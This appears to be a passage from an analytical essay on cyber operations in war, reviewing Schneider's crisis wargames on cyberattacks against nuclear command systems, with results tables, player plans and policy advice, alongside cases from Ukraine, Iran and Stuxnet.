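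Kostyuk and Gartzke infer from the small military effect of these attacks that Russia had not expected much from them. That inference is weak, because an attack meant to help an army can fail, and the timing of the satellite attack suggests it was meant to support the invasion. But they also point out that Russian troops used Ukraine's commercial networks to communicate, and that Russia could learn more by listening to those networks than by shutting them down. An invader may therefore have good reasons not to use the supporting attacks that many players chose.

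Schneider saw the opening of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as consistent with her games. In a March 2022 commentary posted by the Hoover Institution, she wrote that cyber operations in the first few days seemed "more fizzle than bang". Later work largely supports this view. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that cyberattacks increased during the conflict but that Russia did not launch an all-out cyberwar. Russia seems to have put more effort into misinformation and undermining support for Kyiv. This matches the players' interest in narratives, except that Russia continued these efforts during the war, when the players had switched to supporting military operations.

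Ukraine may be an unusual case. The Carnegie Endowment's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* (2023) says Russian attacks may have been less effective partly because of Russia's distinctive approach to cyber warfare and the outside help Ukraine received. Outsiders have only fragmentary evidence of what each side expected its cyber operations to achieve. Elcano Royal Institute's *The cyberwar that never was* attributes the limited cyber campaign to the outlook of Russian decision-makers, so leaders with another outlook might fight differently.

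The 2026 war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition shows how much depends on preparation. Aybars Tuncdogan, an information security scholar at King's College London, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Iran's cyber activity was hard to see at first and had limited strategic effect. Iran later increased its influence operations, disruptive attacks and attacks on exposed infrastructure, but these never became a major part of its response.

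Tuncdogan thinks restraint explains some of this. A deadly cyberattack on the United States might have increased American support for a war that was unpopular there. But restraint cannot explain the weak results against Israel, since the two countries were already firing missiles at each other. His main explanation is that cyber operations work more like espionage than firepower.

He illustrates this with an imaginary attempt to reduce the output of a munitions plant. The attackers first study the plant's employees, suppliers and technology, perhaps for years. They break into an outlying part of its network, such as the email system, but the account they steal gives them no access to the production equipment. So they return to reconnaissance, using what they have learned to look for another way in. If they reach the equipment, they have to slow production without making the fault look deliberate.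 A state that begins this work after war breaks out has to do it while defenders are already looking for intruders.

The United States and Israel had spent years gaining access to Iranian networks. They reportedly used cameras and communications systems to locate targets. This is support in Schneider's sense. A cyber operation that destroys nothing itself can still make an air strike deadlier, for example when a hacked camera helps a pilot find the target.

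Katie Sutton, who leads cyber policy at the Pentagon, said it receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The shortage is driving a push to expand those forces and integrate AI into their work. It is also consistent with the gap between the game, where teams readily paired cyberattacks with military force, and the historical record, in which states seldom managed to do so.

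Some real cyberattacks have succeeded. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. Kostyuk and Gartzke treat it as a substitute for Israeli air strikes. A case like this could easily be absent from Schneider's games, because they begin after a crisis has started and Stuxnet's makers worked without that time pressure.

A more recent cyberattack hit hundreds of French supermarkets, causing fires and destroying food worth tens of millions of euros. French authorities blamed Iran, according to Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*. The attack fits poorly with the two uses that dominated the games, diplomacy and support for armies in the field. It is strong evidence that cyberattacks can do serious physical harm, but it would count against Schneider's view of escalation only if it had led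 France or Iran to use more force against the other.

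## Attacks on nuclear command systems as the exception

Most teams in the International Crisis Wargame used ordinary cyberattacks alongside diplomacy or military force. An attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was more valuable to them because it might stop the other side from launching any nuclear weapons.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors that warn of an attack, the command posts where leaders decide how to respond, and the radio, satellite and cable links that carry their orders to submarines, bombers and missile silos. Much of the American system relied on old analogue equipment until the United States began modernising it in 2017, at a cost Schneider and colleagues put at more than $77 billion. They wanted to know how leaders would behave if hackers could shut such a system down.

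Their 2023 article tests three rival views of uncertainty. One is that uncertainty leads to preemption, in which a state strikes first out of fear. On this view, a government that worries about losing control of its nuclear weapons may fire them while it still can. Ashton Carter, who later became US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that the superpowers might come to "take seriously the need to strike first". If the preemption view is right, teams with only a vulnerability should have used nuclear weapons most often.

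If uncertainty instead makes leaders cautious, vulnerable teams should have used nuclear weapons less than other teams, and those that also had an exploit should have hesitated to use it. If the danger is misplaced certainty, teams with an exploit should have been the most aggressive, because they would have trusted it enough to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

### What the organisers told the teams

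The organisers told teams with an exploit that they had "a new cyber exploit/access to attack Other State's NC3" with a high probability of success. It would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an undetermined time. The attack would be relatively covert, although Other State might eventually trace it, and nobody knew how long the access would last. They described the vulnerability in nearly the same words and added that it was "unclear how to mitigate" it.

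Schneider and colleagues deliberately described an unusually powerful cyber exploit. They thought a real state would be this vulnerable only if its command system were highly centralised and had very few backups. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, and they reasoned that if even this exploit made no difference, weaker ones would not either. But it did make a difference, so the results show what people might do with a nearly perfect exploit. They are much weaker evidence of what people would do with the unreliable ones that states are more likely to have.

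### Results by group

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, but some teams with an exploit did in the second. The numbers of teams in the table are calculated from the percentages and group sizes that Schneider and colleagues published, so some may be off by one. For example, the table shows eight nuclear attacks, but the article's overall rate of 9% implies nine.

| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on NC3, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
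|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% (11 of 27) | 82% (20 of 24) | 21% (5 of 24) |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% (11 of 30) | 92% (24 of 26) | 11% (3 of 26) |
| Vulnerability only | 28% (8 of 30) | Just over 30% of both groups without an exploit (about 15 of 47) | 0 of 23 |
| Neither | 28% (8 of 28) | Included in the row above | 0 of 24 |

The link between the exploit and nuclear use is stronger than eight cases might suggest. If the exploit had no effect, the chance that all eight attacks would come from the 50 teams that had it would be about 1 in 270. This calculation, like the others below, is not from the article. It assumes the teams were independent, which is only roughly true because teams in the same session often had similar backgrounds.

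Finer comparisons between teams provide much weaker evidence. Teams with only an exploit launched five nuclear attacks and teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability launched three, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time. The game therefore does not show whether being vulnerable makes a team with an exploit more careful with nuclear weapons.

The exploit's effect on nuclear alerts is also uncertain. In the first scenario, 22 of 57 teams with an exploit put their forces on alert, compared with 16 of 58 without one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time. In the second scenario, almost 90% of teams with an exploit went on alert. The overall rate was 81%, which implies that about 34 of the 47 teams without an exploit did too. This difference is close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and changing the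 count by one or two teams could put it on either side.

The most robust contrast by far is in whether teams used the exploit. In the second scenario, about 44 of the 50 teams that had one used it.

### From the exploit to attacks on nuclear forces

Asked why they had used the exploit, players most often said they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. This aim is defensive and understandable when the enemy is considering a first strike, but Other State could see the same act as the start of an attack meant to disarm it.

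Schneider and colleagues found that 43 of the written plans for the second scenario explicitly discussed counterforce, meaning attacks to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3. In 20 plans the cyberattack was the entire counterforce effort, and in 19 it accompanied other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. The other four plans relied only on other kinds of attack, and all four came from teams without an exploit.

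The exploit encourages physical attacks because it disables the enemy's weapons without destroying them. Once Other State regains control, it can launch them, and it now has a reason to. A team that has used the exploit therefore has a strong incentive to destroy the weapons while they are disabled. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, in which a state with a brief cyber advantage has to back it with other forces before it ends.

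One exploit-only team planned to disable Other State's NC3, "use conventional attacks to destroy Other Country's nuclear weapons", and then retake the lost territory. Another meant to use the exploit and give Other State three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack. A third put its own nuclear forces on alert before using the exploit, to make them harder to destroy in a first strike.

These plans are weaker evidence about cause and effect than the figures on nuclear use. Schneider and colleagues report that exploit-only teams were more likely to choose air or maritime strikes on nuclear forces, but they do not break down the 43 plans by group. A team already determined to disarm Other State would naturally add a cyberattack to its air strikes, so finding both in one plan does not show that the cyberattack inspired the strikes.

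### Why vulnerability alone mostly produced restraint

There was little support for the preemption theory in the wargames. No vulnerability-only team used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario these teams were the least likely to go on nuclear alert. No team in any group wrote in its plan that fear of a cyber vulnerability was the reason for a nuclear attack.

But the team counts cannot show that vulnerability reduced nuclear use, because the teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability did not use nuclear weapons either. The sample of 23 teams also cannot rule out a small risk. If 12% of such teams would launch a nuclear attack, about one in twenty samples of that size would still include no launches.

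The evidence for restraint comes from players' own accounts. On the vulnerability-only teams, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. One team wrote that it must "avoid nuclear war if possible as they have access to our C3". A player on another team doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

Some of these players doubted that they could use nuclear weapons more than they worried about using them. One explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to." The argument for preemption applies to a government that still controls its weapons but expects to lose that control. In the game, Other State already had access to the players' nuclear command system and could exploit it at any moment, so players may have thought it was too late to act first. A warning that Other State would gain access within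 a week would have tested the theory better.

Some teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability did something like preemption, but they struck first with the cyber weapon. One team wrote, "We must assume our NC3 system is compromised," and planned to attack Other State's NC3 to buy time. Being vulnerable may have held such teams back in the first scenario, where they used the exploit about half as often as exploit-only teams, 45% of which used it. The difference was only about five or six teams, and it had disappeared by the second scenario.

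The nuclear taboo also seems to have restrained players of all kinds. One called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Another, playing the head of state, reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use them. A survey of individuals would have counted that player's preference as a vote for nuclear war, but the game recorded the cabinet's decision.

### Handing over the launch decision

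Vulnerable teams still took risks with their nuclear forces. Many tried to protect their ability to retaliate through predelegation, giving lower commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons. Some wanted to automate the launch decision. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", a reference to systems that retaliate even if the leadership can no longer give the command.

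These measures make an attack on NC3 less useful, because cutting off the leaders no longer prevents a launch. Some teams planned to announce the measures as a deterrent. But they also remove safeguards. A commander who loses contact with the capital may not know whether the cause is a hack, a broken cable or a nuclear strike, and under predelegation a wrong guess can start a nuclear war.

It is unclear how common such plans were, since Schneider and colleagues say "many" but give no count. The response form had no box for predelegation or automation, so the players had to think of these measures themselves. That makes their written plans stronger evidence than ticked boxes would be, but a team could have favoured the measures without writing them down.

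The most alarming plan came in the first scenario, from a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability. It would have authorised lower-level commanders to launch nuclear retaliation for a successful attack on NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Many players who used their exploit chose it as a "less escalatory option", often because they expected it to stay secret. Against that team, their choice could have started a nuclear war. Players did not discover this mistake during the game because it had no opposing teams.

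### Were the players overconfident?

Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence in the exploit. But the organisers had told these players that the exploit would probably work, so the teams had reason to be confident in it. The game also had no umpire, so there was no outcome to compare with the players' confidence.

The researchers reply that players discounted the vulnerability even though its description was almost identical. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the weakness or to demonstrate that their systems could survive an attack. Schneider and colleagues say they had told players it could not be fixed. But the actual wording was milder, "unclear how to mitigate", and looking for a fix is a sensible response to that.

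The organisers also stated the exploit's chances of success as fact, but presented the vulnerability as an intelligence report of what Other State believed about its own weapon. A careful player could reasonably trust the report less. Still, many players took the vulnerability seriously enough to doubt that their nuclear weapons would work.

The teams that planned attacks without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. About 15 of the 47 teams without an exploit included a cyberattack on NC3 in their second plan, although the organisers had told them that they had no access. One team with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability proposed to "deter nuclear attack by cyber attack on nuclear C3". Every team's printed list of actions included such an attack, which may have encouraged this. But many of these teams made the attack central to their strategy, which is harder to explain by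 the list.

Players may also have been overconfident about how Other State would react. The organisers had warned that Other State might eventually trace the attack, and nothing in the description of the exploit suggested a mild response. Such confidence could be dangerous even if the exploit worked perfectly.

Schneider and colleagues recommend testing how changes to the exploit affect players' willingness to use it. If teams used an exploit with a 30% chance of success as readily as one with a 90% chance, that would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

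Schneider's recent account depends less on attackers being wrongly confident. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast interview, she said she had expected uncertainty to be the main route to war. In her games, uncertainty instead slowed players down, while cyber capabilities made them more confident. She now worries about command networks with so few critical points that an attacker can be sure of disabling them. The attacker's confidence would then be justified, and it would make a first strike more tempting.

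### Advice for governments

Schneider and colleagues advise states to build command networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between the remaining points. An attacker would then be less sure of success and, they hope, less likely to try. They also want governments to discuss the dangers of predelegation and automation. They favour restraint in attacking other states' nuclear command systems, but acknowledge that no government can verify whether its rivals are doing the same.

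The game gives only indirect support for the advice about networks. Every exploit in it had a high chance of success, so it did not show how players behave when the odds are worse. Among the teams that left their exploit unused, the researchers stress two motives, saving it for later and fear of nuclear retaliation, rather than doubt that it would work. Other teams planned an attack without any access, so a harder target might not discourage people like them. A resilient network would still limit the damage if they tried.

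Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) adds that building resilience through more command posts and connections costs money and can weaken central control over who may launch. States that keep only a few command posts would have to defend them especially well. She considers these posts the most dangerous targets for a cyberattack but also the hardest, because an intruder would need physical access to cables or a position from which to intercept encrypted signals. She thinks attacks that corrupt the data leaders rely on are more likely, but the exploit in the game did not corrupt data.

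In her 2022 commentary on Ukraine, posted by the Hoover Institution, Schneider doubted that ordinary Russian cyberattacks would draw NATO into the war, but called a cyber operation that made nuclear war more likely "by far the most dangerous form of escalation". Washington and Moscow had never agreed to leave each other's nuclear command systems alone. She warned that leaders might be tempted to attack these systems to neutralise a nuclear threat during a conventional war. She did not claim that the game could predict what Russia or the United States would do.

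She wrote that teams with exploits "overwhelmingly used them". That is true of the second scenario, but only about a third did so in the first. She also wrote in the commentary that a minority of players would escalate whatever capabilities or vulnerabilities they had. That may be true of individuals, some of whom pushed for nuclear use but failed to persuade their teams. But it does not explain the nuclear attacks that teams chose. Random assignment should have spread such players across all four groups, yet all the attacks came from teams with an exploit.

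### The maritime games

Schneider's next series, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, looked at other parts of the nuclear system. Its archive record lists two experiments, one on the structure of early-warning networks and one on cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear platforms such as submarines and bombers.

The briefing for the Hoover Institution's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game* (2023) describes two equal nuclear powers that each hold half of Gray Island, which lies midway between them. Other State announces that it will reunite the island and may be moving nuclear missiles there. The game addresses some weaknesses of the earlier series by having the organisers play the adversary and letting the first move affect the second. Teams must also choose nuclear orders and write a military plan alongside their overall strategy, which should make decisions about predelegation easier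 to count.

But the briefing may have influenced players' choices. It includes a sample plan that predelegates launch authority and orders cyberattacks on early-warning satellites. If players did the same, it would be hard to tell whether the crisis or the example had prompted them. Schneider does not appear to have published results from the series, and her 2026 article takes its evidence about overconfidence from the International Crisis Wargame.
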